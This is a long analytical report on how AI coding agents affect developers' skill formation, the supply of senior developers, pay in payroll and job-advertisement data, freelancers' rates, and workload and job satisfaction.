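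The trial was also small and lasted about an hour. A pilot with 20 people found a larger gap in quiz scores, which makes a fluke less likely. The quiz tested whether participants could find faults in code as well as recall what they had learned, but they took it minutes after the tasks. The results therefore don't show whether the people without AI still knew Trio a month later, or whether the others would have caught up after a few more tasks.

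GPT-4o was already an old model when the trial came out, and it worked as an assistant, not an agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent by having 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

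The agent's users built better pages faster, but they understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, even though they started from better code, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version.

Students who reviewed and accepted the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but less than the average chatbot user. This is discouraging because developers increasingly spend their time reviewing code. However, the agent's users did not clearly do worse on questions about what would happen if a piece of code changed, which is close to what a reviewer has to work out. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is well behind the models of late 2026.

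Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later gain could be due to chance. The average effect across 14 other studies was 0.19 standard deviations.

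The difference may come partly from participants' goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and based part of their pay on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told participants to finish as fast as they could, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a deadline. It is also easier to learn facts about gene editing from a chatbot's explanation than to learn debugging that way.

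Goedecke objects that developers who work faster get more chances to learn. If each task teaches 75 percent as much as before, as Goedecke supposes, a developer has to do at least 1.33 times as many tasks to learn as much in total. In Chen and Stratton's company data, pull requests rose by 23 percent with agents, so total learning would fall by about 8 percent (0.75 × 1.23 ≈ 0.92). The heaviest adopters on GitHub made 2.5 times as many pull requests, which would mean a large gain. But the 75 percent figure is only a supposition, and a developer who delegates everything may learn far less from each task. Doing many quick tasks may also teach a developer where things are in a program but not how to find a difficult bug.

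*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. The data do not show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick repairs. After ChatGPT's release, users with one standard deviation more of this pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 percent of the average gain. Yao found no clear relationship among users who also took part in elite contests that ban AI. This correlation relies on a guess about who used AI, but if it is roughly right, the long-run harm to the average learner is real and fairly small.

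### What juniors and seniors say

Interviews give a better idea of how these effects might arise at work. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) covers 10 junior developers with up to a year's experience and 10 seniors with at least five. The juniors had half an hour to fix three bugs in a web application with the agentic editor Cursor, and five of them fixed all three. Afterwards, six of the ten rated their ability to code without AI lower than they had before. Half an hour is too short to lose much skill, so they had probably become more realistic about their ability, or just less confident.

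One senior developer complained that juniors now report that something is broken without suggesting why. A junior who avoided agents said that using one might make him faster this time but not the next.

Yu and Moon interviewed eight students or recent graduates and six seniors in South Korea. The seniors said AI had let them take on small jobs they would once have given to juniors. A startup founder had let many juniors go and noticed no loss of output, although he had learned the trade through the kind of work they did. An engineer at a large company was the exception, saying that juniors there still did much the same work as before, with AI added. One student got the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where AI could not do the assignments.

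Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and juniors in Brazil, most of whom used AI only for work they could check. One, however, let AI write a business rule that he did not understand for a financial project. The client found an error in it, and the team had to undo the change. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors had largely stopped asking seniors how to write something and asked about design or company rules instead. This could even speed up their development, since seniors have to know these things.

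The researchers recruited these small samples largely through personal contacts, and people cannot easily tell how much they would have learned without AI. Nearly everyone in the Brazilian study said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly everyone denied that it had happened to them. The interviews therefore show how juniors might miss out on learning, but they don't measure how much skill juniors lack as a result.

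### Skill loss among experienced developers

Shen and Tamkin's trial doesn't show that developers are losing skills, because its participants had never used Trio and so had no knowledge of it to lose. Some writers still treat it as evidence of loss. *Agents That Teach* (2026), for example, cites it for an erosion of abilities such as debugging. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test experienced developers without AI, let them delegate for a year or so, and test them again.

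Most of the evidence comes from other professions. Yao describes a study of endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, they found growths in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. That is worrying, but a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

Two other studies that Yao cites are more reassuring. Call-centre staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before adopting it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, seniors who had drafted with AI did better than the comparison group on a later task without it. Juniors did no better on average, but their results were more often either poor or good, which may mean that some had learned from the tool and others had let it do the work.

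Whether developers lose skill may depend largely on whether they keep practising. The accountants in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study forgot a process that they had stopped practising once software took it over, whereas the lawyers were still drafting. A senior developer who reads every line of an agent's code and questions its design is more like the lawyers, while one who runs five agents and glances at their test results is more like the accountants. Skill loss among experienced developers is therefore plausible, especially for those who delegate nearly everything, but the case for it rests mostly on analogy. The case that developers fail to learn is supported by randomized experiments with programmers, though these are short.

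### Training that preserves learning

If the way people use AI matters as much as it seems to, changing the tool or the rules for using it should help. The best-known test is a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) ranks among the strongest evidence in the field. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. According to Yao's summary, a version that gave hints also improved practice results, but without the loss on the exam.

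Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered some learners away from having AI do the work and compared them with people who used the same AI freely. Steering raised later scores in four of the experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, but not in the other two. In one of those two, written advice got students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results. Because of the comparison group, the gains do not show that steered learners learned more than they would have without AI.

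In programming, *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a 54-person trial in which the makers of a learning system compared it with two other assistants. The reported gains were largest with this system, which withheld complete solutions and gave learners a place to write, run and debug their own code. One of the other assistants also withheld solutions but had no place to work on code. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the result fits the idea that people learn debugging through practice.

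Commercial products have similar settings, such as Claude Code's Learning mode and ChatGPT's Study Mode, but Shen and Tamkin's trial did not test them. Its results suggest that making juniors retype an agent's code would be useless. Asking them to explain the code, or to predict where it will fail before they run it, seems more promising.

Practices inside companies have less evidence behind them. Feng and colleagues propose that juniors submit their important prompts along with their code so that seniors can see their reasoning, but this would give seniors more to read when review is already the bottleneck. One of Yu and Moon's interviewees described an onboarding scheme in which newcomers start with a change as small as adding a missing full stop, and take it through review and release. The tasks then get larger until newcomers have to find a problem as well as solve it. Goedecke suggests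 that engineers might need to spend a fifth of their time studying their code.

US regulators require nuclear plant operators to train periodically in simulators, and the Federal Aviation Administration urges airlines to let pilots fly by hand. Most software firms have no regulator that would ask for this kind of practice, so they have to choose to pay for it themselves.

### The supply of senior developers

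A firm pays for years to train a junior developer, and a competitor can then hire her away. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training, and AI strengthens that reason by making juniors less useful while they train. Michels and colleagues warn that if organisations stop hiring juniors now, they will have no senior developers in five to ten years.

That is too strong, because today's seniors will not all retire by then. The number of seniors follows a simple rule:

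seniors next year = (1 − d) × seniors now + p × juniors hired five years earlier,

where d is the share of seniors who leave the occupation each year and p is the share of juniors who eventually become seniors. Suppose there are 1,000 seniors, 5 percent leave each year, firms hire 100 juniors a year, and half of them become seniors after five years. The 50 who leave and the 50 who arrive then balance. If junior hiring falls today, the number of seniors changes as follows:

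| Change from today | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms hire 30% fewer juniors | 1,000 | 932 | 880 |
| The same, and only 40% of juniors become seniors | 1,000 | 900 | 823 |
| Firms hire no juniors | 1,000 | 774 | 599 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slowly a shortage develops. None appears for five years, and even if firms stop hiring juniors entirely, more than three-quarters of the seniors remain after ten. The second row adds poorer learning, which Althoff and Reichardt's model also predicts when AI leaves people fewer challenging tasks. This makes the shortage noticeably worse than in the first row, even though firms hire just as many juniors.

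A shortage would raise seniors' pay if firms still wanted as many of them. If each 1 percent rise in pay makes firms want 1 percent fewer seniors, a 7 percent smaller supply would raise pay by about 7 percent. The gain would go to people who are already senior and to the juniors who still get hired and learn the job. One senior in Yu and Moon's study said his generation was fine because its long experience let it judge AI's output, which the next generation would not be able to do.

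He may be too confident. If agents took over a tenth of seniors' work, that would more than make up for a 7 percent shortage. Another senior in the study expected people who have built things with AI since childhood to start work at a senior level, which would make the old route through simple coding jobs less important. Firms could also start hiring juniors again once seniors became expensive, though those juniors would take years to become seniors.

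Junior hiring began to fall in 2022 and 2023. If it takes about five years to become a senior, the drop would not reduce the number of seniors until 2027 or 2028. A rise in seniors' pay before then would need a different explanation, such as greater demand for people who can review agents' work.

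## What has happened to developers' pay

It is too early for a shortage of senior developers, but employers already advertise much higher pay for experienced people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Payroll records show far less change in pay. By June 2026, US firms had hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but base pay in those jobs had stayed roughly in line with pay elsewhere. These records leave out freelancers, whose clients can offer less on the very next job.

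### Developers and testers in the official figures

The latest official US medians are for May 2025. Compared with the May 2021 figures, also from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, developers have moved further ahead of the people who test their work:

| | May 2021 | May 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software developers | $120,730 | $135,980 | +13% |
| QA analysts and testers | $98,220 | $104,300 | +6% |
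| Gap | $22,510 | $31,680 | +41% |

Consumer prices rose by about 19 percent over those four years, so median pay fell in real terms by about 6 percent for developers and 11 percent for testers. More than half of that inflation occurred before ChatGPT was released, so the fall is poor evidence that AI reduced pay.

The gap between developers' and testers' pay is more informative. It grew from 19 to 23 percent of developers' pay, whereas it would be shrinking if developers' work were becoming more like testers'. But the May 2025 figures predate the spread of coding agents through large companies, and the Bureau builds each year's estimates from three years of surveys, so a recent change would barely affect them. The gap could also have widened because AI made testers easier to replace, rather than because developers became more valuable.

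It varies a great deal by industry, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 medians show:

| Industry | Developers | QA analysts and testers | Testers earn less by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software publishers | $164,550 | $101,070 | 39% |
| Computer systems design | $132,050 | $99,960 | 24% |
| Finance and insurance | $135,460 | $104,260 | 23% |
| Manufacturing | $136,330 | $129,930 | 5% |

Checking software does not always pay badly. Manufacturers pay testers nearly as much as developers, perhaps because their testers have to know how a machine behaves when its software fails. Testers and developers also differ in education and experience, so none of these pay gaps reflects only the difference between writing code and checking it.

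Pay within the occupation varies even more. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $82,460 in 2025, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $214,670. Because the range is so wide, a shift in who holds the jobs can change the typical wage substantially.

### How an average rises without a raise

Suppose a firm employs 50 junior developers at $100,000 and 50 seniors at $200,000. Their average pay is $150,000. The firm then stops replacing juniors who leave, until only 30 remain:

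| | Juniors | Seniors | Average pay | Total pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 50 | 50 | $150,000 | $15.0 million |
| After | 30 | 50 | $162,500 | $13.0 million |
| After, with a 5% pay cut for everyone | 30 | 50 | $154,375 | $12.35 million |

In the second row, average pay has risen by 8 percent, although nobody got a raise and the firm spends 13 percent less on developers. In the third row, everyone has taken a pay cut, but the average is still higher than at the start. The firm's median pay would also rise, from $150,000, halfway between the two salaries, to $200,000, because most of the remaining staff are seniors.

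Firms that adopt AI seem to be shifting toward senior staff. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) counts firms as adopters if they advertise for people to integrate AI into the business. Since October 2022, senior headcount at these firms has grown by 31 percent relative to other firms, and junior headcount by 6 percent. If the firm in the example changed its staff in those proportions, its average pay would rise by 3.5 percent even if nobody got a raise. The adopters were growing faster before they adopted AI, so AI may not have caused the shift, but the shift would distort average pay whatever its cause.

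### Payroll records up to June 2026

The best evidence on both jobs and pay comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that were in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work language models could do. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

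They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. But employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (89/110 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

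The 19 percent covers many occupations, including customer service. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, which is updated from the same payrolls, showed large declines in employment for software developers aged 22–25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall in young developers' employment at 20 percent, even though US software job listings have risen by 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles.

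The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell after 2022, at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. The gap came from hiring, as Raymond and Dillon also found at firms that bought Copilot.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people used Anthropic's model Claude for their tasks. Employment of young workers did worse in occupations where users more often handed over the whole task, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in that kind of use. There was no such decline where users more often worked on the task together with the model, and employment of workers aged 41–49 grew slightly faster in those occupations. If the same pattern holds within software, the move from assistants to agents would hurt young developers' employment.

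### What the payrolls show about pay

Average base pay, adjusted for inflation, followed much the same path in exposed and less exposed occupations, for young and older workers alike. Since a fall in junior hiring can distort an average, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and people who had just started:

| Group | Real base pay in more exposed jobs, compared with less exposed jobs |
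| --- | --- |
| People who stayed at the same firm | Grew more slowly, and not only for the young |
| Young new hires | No clear difference |
| Older new hires | Grew modestly faster |

These differences were small compared with the employment gap of about 20 points. The authors conclude that firms have adjusted headcount rather than base pay.

Developers are a slight exception. After ChatGPT came out, base pay grew somewhat faster for 22–25-year-old developers than for older ones, though the difference shrank towards the end of the period. This could be the averaging effect again, if firms mostly stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that fewer young people may have been available, which would both raise their pay and reduce hiring. Revelio Labs finds that computer science enrolment peaked in 2022, but a student who chose another subject in 2023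 would normally not graduate until 2027, too late to explain an early rise in pay. The averaging effect therefore seems more likely.

Base pay may have moved so little because the opposing effects in Autor and Thompson's model cancel out, with AI removing expert tasks in some jobs and easy tasks in others. Another possible reason is that firms avoid cutting salaries, even for new hires, but reduce real pay by giving raises below inflation, such as 2 percent when prices rise by 3 percent. The slower growth for people who stayed would fit this second explanation. However, that effect is small and comes from a group of very different occupations, so it doesn't show that developers in particular are losing out.

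### How much weight the payroll findings can bear

The authors present their results as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. They give three main reasons for caution.

Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the employment gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers, from 18 to 9 percentage points. Part of the original gap may therefore reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

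The trends also differed before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall had returned the two groups to about their 2018–2019 relative levels by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

The third concern is that ADP's clients are not typical. They include few very small firms, and between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in their records but only 2 points in a large government survey. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain some of this difference. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. About half of all developers work in those sectors, so this concern matters less for developers than for the workforce as a whole.

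Job titles were missing for about 30 percent of workers, and the researchers filled in what they could from each person's other records. Without this step, employment among young workers in the most exposed group falls by 8 percent instead of 12.

Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the gap, which suggests that the slump in technology hiring did not create the overall pattern. But because this check excludes developers, it can't show whether the slump explains what happened to them.

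Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that similar relative declines for young workers in exposed jobs appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. They also report that Tucker, using census data, found a 12.4 percent fall in employment among 22–24-year-olds in exposed industries, up to a quarter of it due to monetary policy. AI may account for a considerable part of the rest, but this is not certain.

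Meng and Chen's main point, however, is that studies finding no effect on total employment are too imprecise to rule one out. US workers report that generative AI saves them between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of their hours. Even if firms had cut jobs to match every hour saved, the two main survey comparisons that Meng and Chen re-estimated could not have ruled out the resulting loss.

### What base pay leaves out

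The pay finding is limited because ADP's base pay figures exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are largest in the well-paid, exposed occupations. A hypothetical developer might earn a base salary of $150,000, a bonus of $15,000 and $60,000 a year in shares. If her employer cancelled the bonus and halved the shares, her total pay would fall 20 percent, from $225,000 to $180,000, but the payroll study would record no change.

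Base pay can hide gains just as easily. Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026) reports that employers are paying extra for AI skills largely through bonuses and performance pools, because their official salary ranges have not caught up. Developers paid partly in shares can also become much better off without anyone deciding that their work is worth more, for example if the share price rises by half after they receive the shares.

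Starting offers can also worsen while average base pay barely changes, because only a minority of a firm's developers join in any year. If a tenth of the staff are new and the firm cuts their salaries by 10 percent, average base pay falls by only 1 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at new hires separately, but they would still miss a smaller signing bonus.

A firm can also reduce what it pays for experience by asking for more of it at the same salary. If it used to pay $130,000 for a developer with three years' experience and now pays the same for one with five, starting pay has not moved, but experienced developers have become cheaper. This may well have happened at some firms, since Raymond and Dillon found more experienced recruits after firms could buy Copilot, and job advertisements asked for more experience from 2023. A proper test would compare the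 full starting package, including shares, for people with the same experience in different years.

### Advertised pay by seniority and AI skill

Job advertisements are more up to date than official wages and give a much rosier picture. Duprey (2026), in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs*, reports figures from the job site Indeed for the occupations most and least exposed to AI. They cover far more than software:

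| Change since 2021 | Most exposed | Least exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertised pay, all levels | +46% | +25% |
| Advertised pay, senior jobs | +45% | +28% |

Over the same period, the entry-level share of advertisements in the most exposed occupations fell from 29 to 10 percent, while the senior share rose from 22 to 47 percent. After ChatGPT came out, exposed jobs had an advertised pay premium of about 5.7 percent, or 2.4 percent after Indeed's economists adjusted for seniority. As in the averaging example, but on a larger scale, more than half of the premium came from advertising more senior jobs.

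Some of it remained, and senior pay rose faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere. But 2.4 percent is far from the fortune that Duprey's full headline says survivors are earning. In official figures, developers' median pay rose only 13 percent from 2021 to 2025. The periods and occupations differ, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a 46 percent rise in advertised pay means workers got 46 percent raises.

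Employers advertise a larger premium for AI skills themselves. In *AI Skills Salary Premium*, updated in December 2026, the career-services company NextChapter compares 13,222 US job advertisements that ask for a specific AI skill with 19,423 that never mention AI. The median advertised pay is $195,000 in the first group, about 47 percent more than the $133,000 in the second. Among advertisements for the same kind of work, at the same level and in the same industry, the difference is about 20 percent, or $32,000 a year.

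The comparison covers all kinds of jobs, so the developers' premium may be higher or lower. Companies that want AI skills may also pay well for other reasons. A developer is unlikely to earn another $32,000 by adding a course on AI agents to her CV, especially if she is junior, since junior vacancies for AI work have also fallen sharply.

Comparable evidence from other countries is limited. IANS's *Over 50 pc AI-exposed workers see stagnant pay despite hiring premiums* (2026) reports on an Indeed survey in India, in which 66 percent of employers said they paid significant premiums for AI roles. Among workers who dealt with AI daily, 36 percent said their pay had not changed and 18 percent said it had fallen. Both claims can be true if employers pay more to attract new staff while existing staff wait for their next pay review. The survey does not report results for developers separately.

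### Are existing staff losing ground?

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, provides the clearest evidence of lower pay. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on how people use Claude. After 2023, real wages grew by 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

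This is nearly the reverse of the payroll result, in which employment changed but pay did not. Only 11 of the study's occupations counted as highly exposed, which the economist Ben Zipperer considers too few for a convincing conclusion, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a CNBC report. He also points out that cheaper software may leave companies with more money for other workers. If those workers' pay rises, exposed occupations look worse by comparison even if their own pay has not fallen. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group, though he thinks its effects in the United States may eventually show up more in wages than in job losses.

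The study found that pay fell mainly among low earners, by 10.7 percent in the bottom quarter, with no significant effect on top earners. Most developers earn far more than the typical worker, so even taken at face value, the study does not show that developers have lost pay.

Still, several weak findings suggest that firms may be paying for experience when they hire, and giving less to the experienced people they already have. In ADP's records, people in exposed jobs who stayed with their employer got slightly smaller real raises, while older new hires did slightly better. Indeed's advertisements offer more for senior recruits, and many Indian staff say they get none of the premiums that employers advertise. If firms are paying this way, the developers who gain from AI will mostly be those who change jobs or are able to.

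### Freelancers, whose prices can change faster

A salaried developer's pay usually changes once a year, while a freelancer negotiates a price for every job. A client who believes AI has made the work easier can offer less for the next job, so any effect on pay may appear earlier among freelancers. Freelancers are hard to study, however, because the Bureau's wage survey leaves out the self-employed.

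Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that clients now use AI for routine work and hire freelancers to check and correct the output, at lower rates than they once paid for original work. Many clients see checking as something almost anyone could do. Rajpal also cites experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which people paid less for AI-assisted work even when its quality was the same, because they thought it had taken less effort. Rajpal's position paper draws on interviews still in progress, so it is better evidence of how freelancers experience the change than of how common the change is.

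Translators have already been through something similar. As machine translation improved, much of their work became "post-editing", which means correcting a machine's draft. Agencies and clients price post-editing at a discount to translation from scratch. Whether the translator loses depends on how much faster she can work. If the discount is d, she has to get through

1/(1 − d)

times as many words an hour to earn what she did before.

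Suppose a translator used to charge 10 cents a word and translate 500 words an hour, earning $50 an hour. At 6 cents a word, a 40 percent discount, she needs to edit about 833 words an hour to earn the same. She can probably do that if the draft is good. But she can easily miss a fluent sentence that reverses the meaning of a contract, so she has to compare every sentence with the original. Rajpal notes that this can take more care than translating, so the translator may do harder work for less money.

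The same can happen with code. Say a freelancer used to build a booking page for a small hotel in 20 hours for $1,000, or $50 an hour. The owner now has an AI system build the page and offers her $400 to fix it. If the job takes eight hours, she still earns $50 an hour. If she spends another four finding out why one guest can see another's booking, she earns $33 an hour. The owner may not understand why it took so long, because the page seemed to work when he sent it.

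This is the central point of Rajpal's argument. Catching a plausible-looking bug can require more expertise than writing the code, which should make good checkers scarce and expensive. Proofreaders' pay did rise as their easier tasks disappeared, and testers in manufacturing earn nearly as much as developers. But clients pay extra for a good checker only if they can tell good checkers from bad ones. A software company can have its own engineers judge a checker's work, but the hotel owner can't and may choose the cheapest offer. The discount is therefore probably largest among clients who know least about software.

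Freelance coders also have less protection than translators, whose professional associations publish guidance on rates. Better machine translation reduced the work left for post-editors, and coding agents that test and repair their own output could likewise reduce the work for freelancers who have moved into fixing AI-written code.

Findings on freelancers fit parts of this account. Rajpal cites a study by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, who found that demand for freelancers fell after ChatGPT's release, most sharply in coding, writing and image-making. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both contracts and earnings. Top-rated freelancers did no better than others and may have done worse. In salaried work, by contrast, experience has so far protected people. One possible reason is that senior employees know their firm's systems, while even top-rated freelancers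 usually start each job without knowing the client's code.

Neither finding establishes what has happened to coding rates, because a freelancer's earnings also fall if she gets less work at the same rate. Direct evidence on rates is missing. The closest substitute is advertised hourly pay, which is rising more slowly than advertised salaries in the sectors that Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) examined. Employers in those sectors are more likely to hire freelancers and contractors by the hour, but also interns and entry-level staff, so the figure also covers workers who are not freelancers, and it is not specific to coding.

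A freelance platform could measure rates from its own records, but a simple average would mislead here too. Suppose half of all coding jobs pay $30 an hour and half pay $70, for an average of $50. If clients started using AI to do the $30 jobs themselves, the average would rise to $70, even though no freelancer had changed their rates and half the jobs had disappeared. The platform would have to compare what the same freelancers charge for similar jobs over time, and count checking AI-written code separately from writing code.

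## Workload, monitoring and control over the job

An employer can expect more work from developers without changing their pay. Yu Min, an Amazon engineer in Seattle, described his workload in a Chinese magazine article that 凤凰网 republished in July 2026. Code that had taken him four days half a year earlier now took one or two. He said each member of his group used to submit one or two pieces of code a day and now submits four to six. Another Amazon engineer said that a project that once had ten people might now get five.

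Halving a team makes sense only if agents make all of its work twice as fast. In the earlier example, agents cut the time for a feature only from 100 hours to 90. Without agents, ten people would each spend 10 hours on it. With agents, five people would each spend 18 hours, or 80 percent more. A manager who looks only at coding speed can easily overload a team.

### More code to check and to answer for

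Someone has to review the extra submissions. If the members of Yu's group each review as many submissions as they make, at 20 minutes per review, going from 1.5 submissions a day to 5 raises each member's daily reviewing time from 30 minutes to 100.

Pull requests may also be getting larger. In Chen and Stratton's company data, lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, so the average pull request grew by about 6 percent. Among the heaviest adopters on GitHub, lines of code grew 17.3-fold and pull requests 2.5-fold, which works out to about seven times as many lines per pull request, though some of their code probably never went through a pull request. At most companies, then, the extra reviewing probably comes more from the number of pull requests than from their size.

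Poor code takes longer to review. In the survey for *AI’s impact on software engineers in 2026* (2026), an engineering lead at a European company with more than 10,000 staff complained that the volume of low-quality, partly AI-generated work had made meaningful review very difficult. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, uses the term "slop grenades" for AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. The sender looks productive, but the time spent on repairs counts against whoever has to make them.

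Developers also have to answer for code that no person wrote. If the online shop's agent writes code that lets customers redirect strangers' parcels, the shop will blame the developer who gave the agent the task and the one who approved the result. Yu thinks that when the AI makes a mistake, the programmer is probably at fault for giving it imprecise instructions or too little context. That standard is harsh, because the missing context may be something nobody told the programmer either, such as the warehouse's four o'clock deadline.

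Such code can be hard to repair. The software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between a system and its team's understanding of it. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, retells Storey's example of a student team that, seven or eight weeks into a project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain the project's design decisions. One student team is weak evidence, but in an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, people who used an agent also understood their own code much less well.

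Engineers may also have more repairs to make after release. In a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a research team at Google, more than 80 percent said AI had made them more productive. But Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that respondents who used more AI also had to withdraw or patch released code more often. This is a correlation, and teams in a hurry may both use more AI and release more faulty code.

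### Hours and pace

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that employees at one US technology company took on more tasks, worked faster and worked longer hours after adopting AI. The company had not required them to use it, and nobody ordered them to work more. They began writing prompts during lunch, breaks and meetings, and some found their breaks less refreshing. Results may differ at other companies.

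The New Zealand firm Multitudes, which tracks the work of software teams, studied more than 500 developers. With AI, they merged 27.2 percent more pull requests and made 19.6 percent more commits outside normal hours. They were producing more code at all hours, so the increase in out-of-hours commits may not mean that they worked longer. If their total commits grew as fast as their merged pull requests, the share made outside normal hours fell slightly. An agent may also finish a commit after its user has stopped work. Multitudes' interviews are better evidence of longer hours, because people described extra pressure to get work done. The company does not claim to have proved that AI was the cause.

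Suh and Oh (2026) found the opposite in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a survey of 5,512 workers in all occupations in South Korea. In mid-2025, they asked workers how AI had changed the time their tasks took. Those who had used AI in the previous week worked 3.8 percent less on average, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them had saved hardly any time. The correlation between time saved and extra output was almost zero (0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the savings as leisure on the job. But workers estimated both their time savings and their extra output themselves, and errors in those estimates could hide a real connection.

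Developers may find it harder than other workers to keep the time AI saves them for themselves, because managers can count their pull requests and finished tasks. In a survey by Atlassian (2025), which sells software for managing such work, 99 percent of developers said AI saved them time, and 68 percent said it saved them more than 10 hours a week. They reported using that time for more work, namely improving code, developing new features and writing documentation. The reported hours are doubtful because developers in METR's trial misjudged how AI had affected their speed.

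Software engineers who save time with AI agents can still end up more tired. Simon Willison, who has been programming for 25 years, can run four agents on four problems at once but is worn out by about 11 in the morning. "I am getting more time, but I am exhausted," he told Business Insider. He has to remember what each agent is doing and judge its results, without the stretches of routine typing that used to come between decisions.

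In *Escaping the LLM Coding Rat Race*, Stannard describes giving up video games and most other leisure to keep agents busy at all times. Stannard did this out of a fear of falling behind, and now calls that fear nonsense. Unlike a closed laptop, an idle agent can feel like a wasted opportunity. Business Insider reports that some developers get breaks from the technology because they have to wait for their token limits to reset.

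### Whether developers like the work

In *The Joy of Programming*, Rinaldi (2026) describes having always loved creating things and solving problems with code. For Rinaldi, agents have made creating things better and solving problems significantly worse. Rinaldi can now build ideas that used to require more time or skill, but loses the satisfaction of finding a bug when an agent finds it instead.

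People whose jobs mainly involved solving problems for somebody else may gain less. Srinivasa Desikan quotes a junior engineer at a large San Francisco company who felt he had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing on his manager's instructions. He grieved that a skill he had spent years building was now available to anyone. Kasra Kyanzadeh joined OpenAI's Codex team in June 2026 and left software for filmmaking two months later. According to The News International's *OpenAI engineer quite coding for filmmaking* (2026), he complained that working with coding agents had made him lonelier.

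A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper on open-source developers offers some evidence of this loneliness. With AI, the developers spent more of their time writing code and less on managing projects, such as reviewing other people's contributions. Manuel Hoffmann, a co-author, observed that they needed to interact with others less. These developers could largely choose their own tasks, and they chose coding over review. Company developers who have moved from coding towards review may therefore be doing work many would not have chosen.

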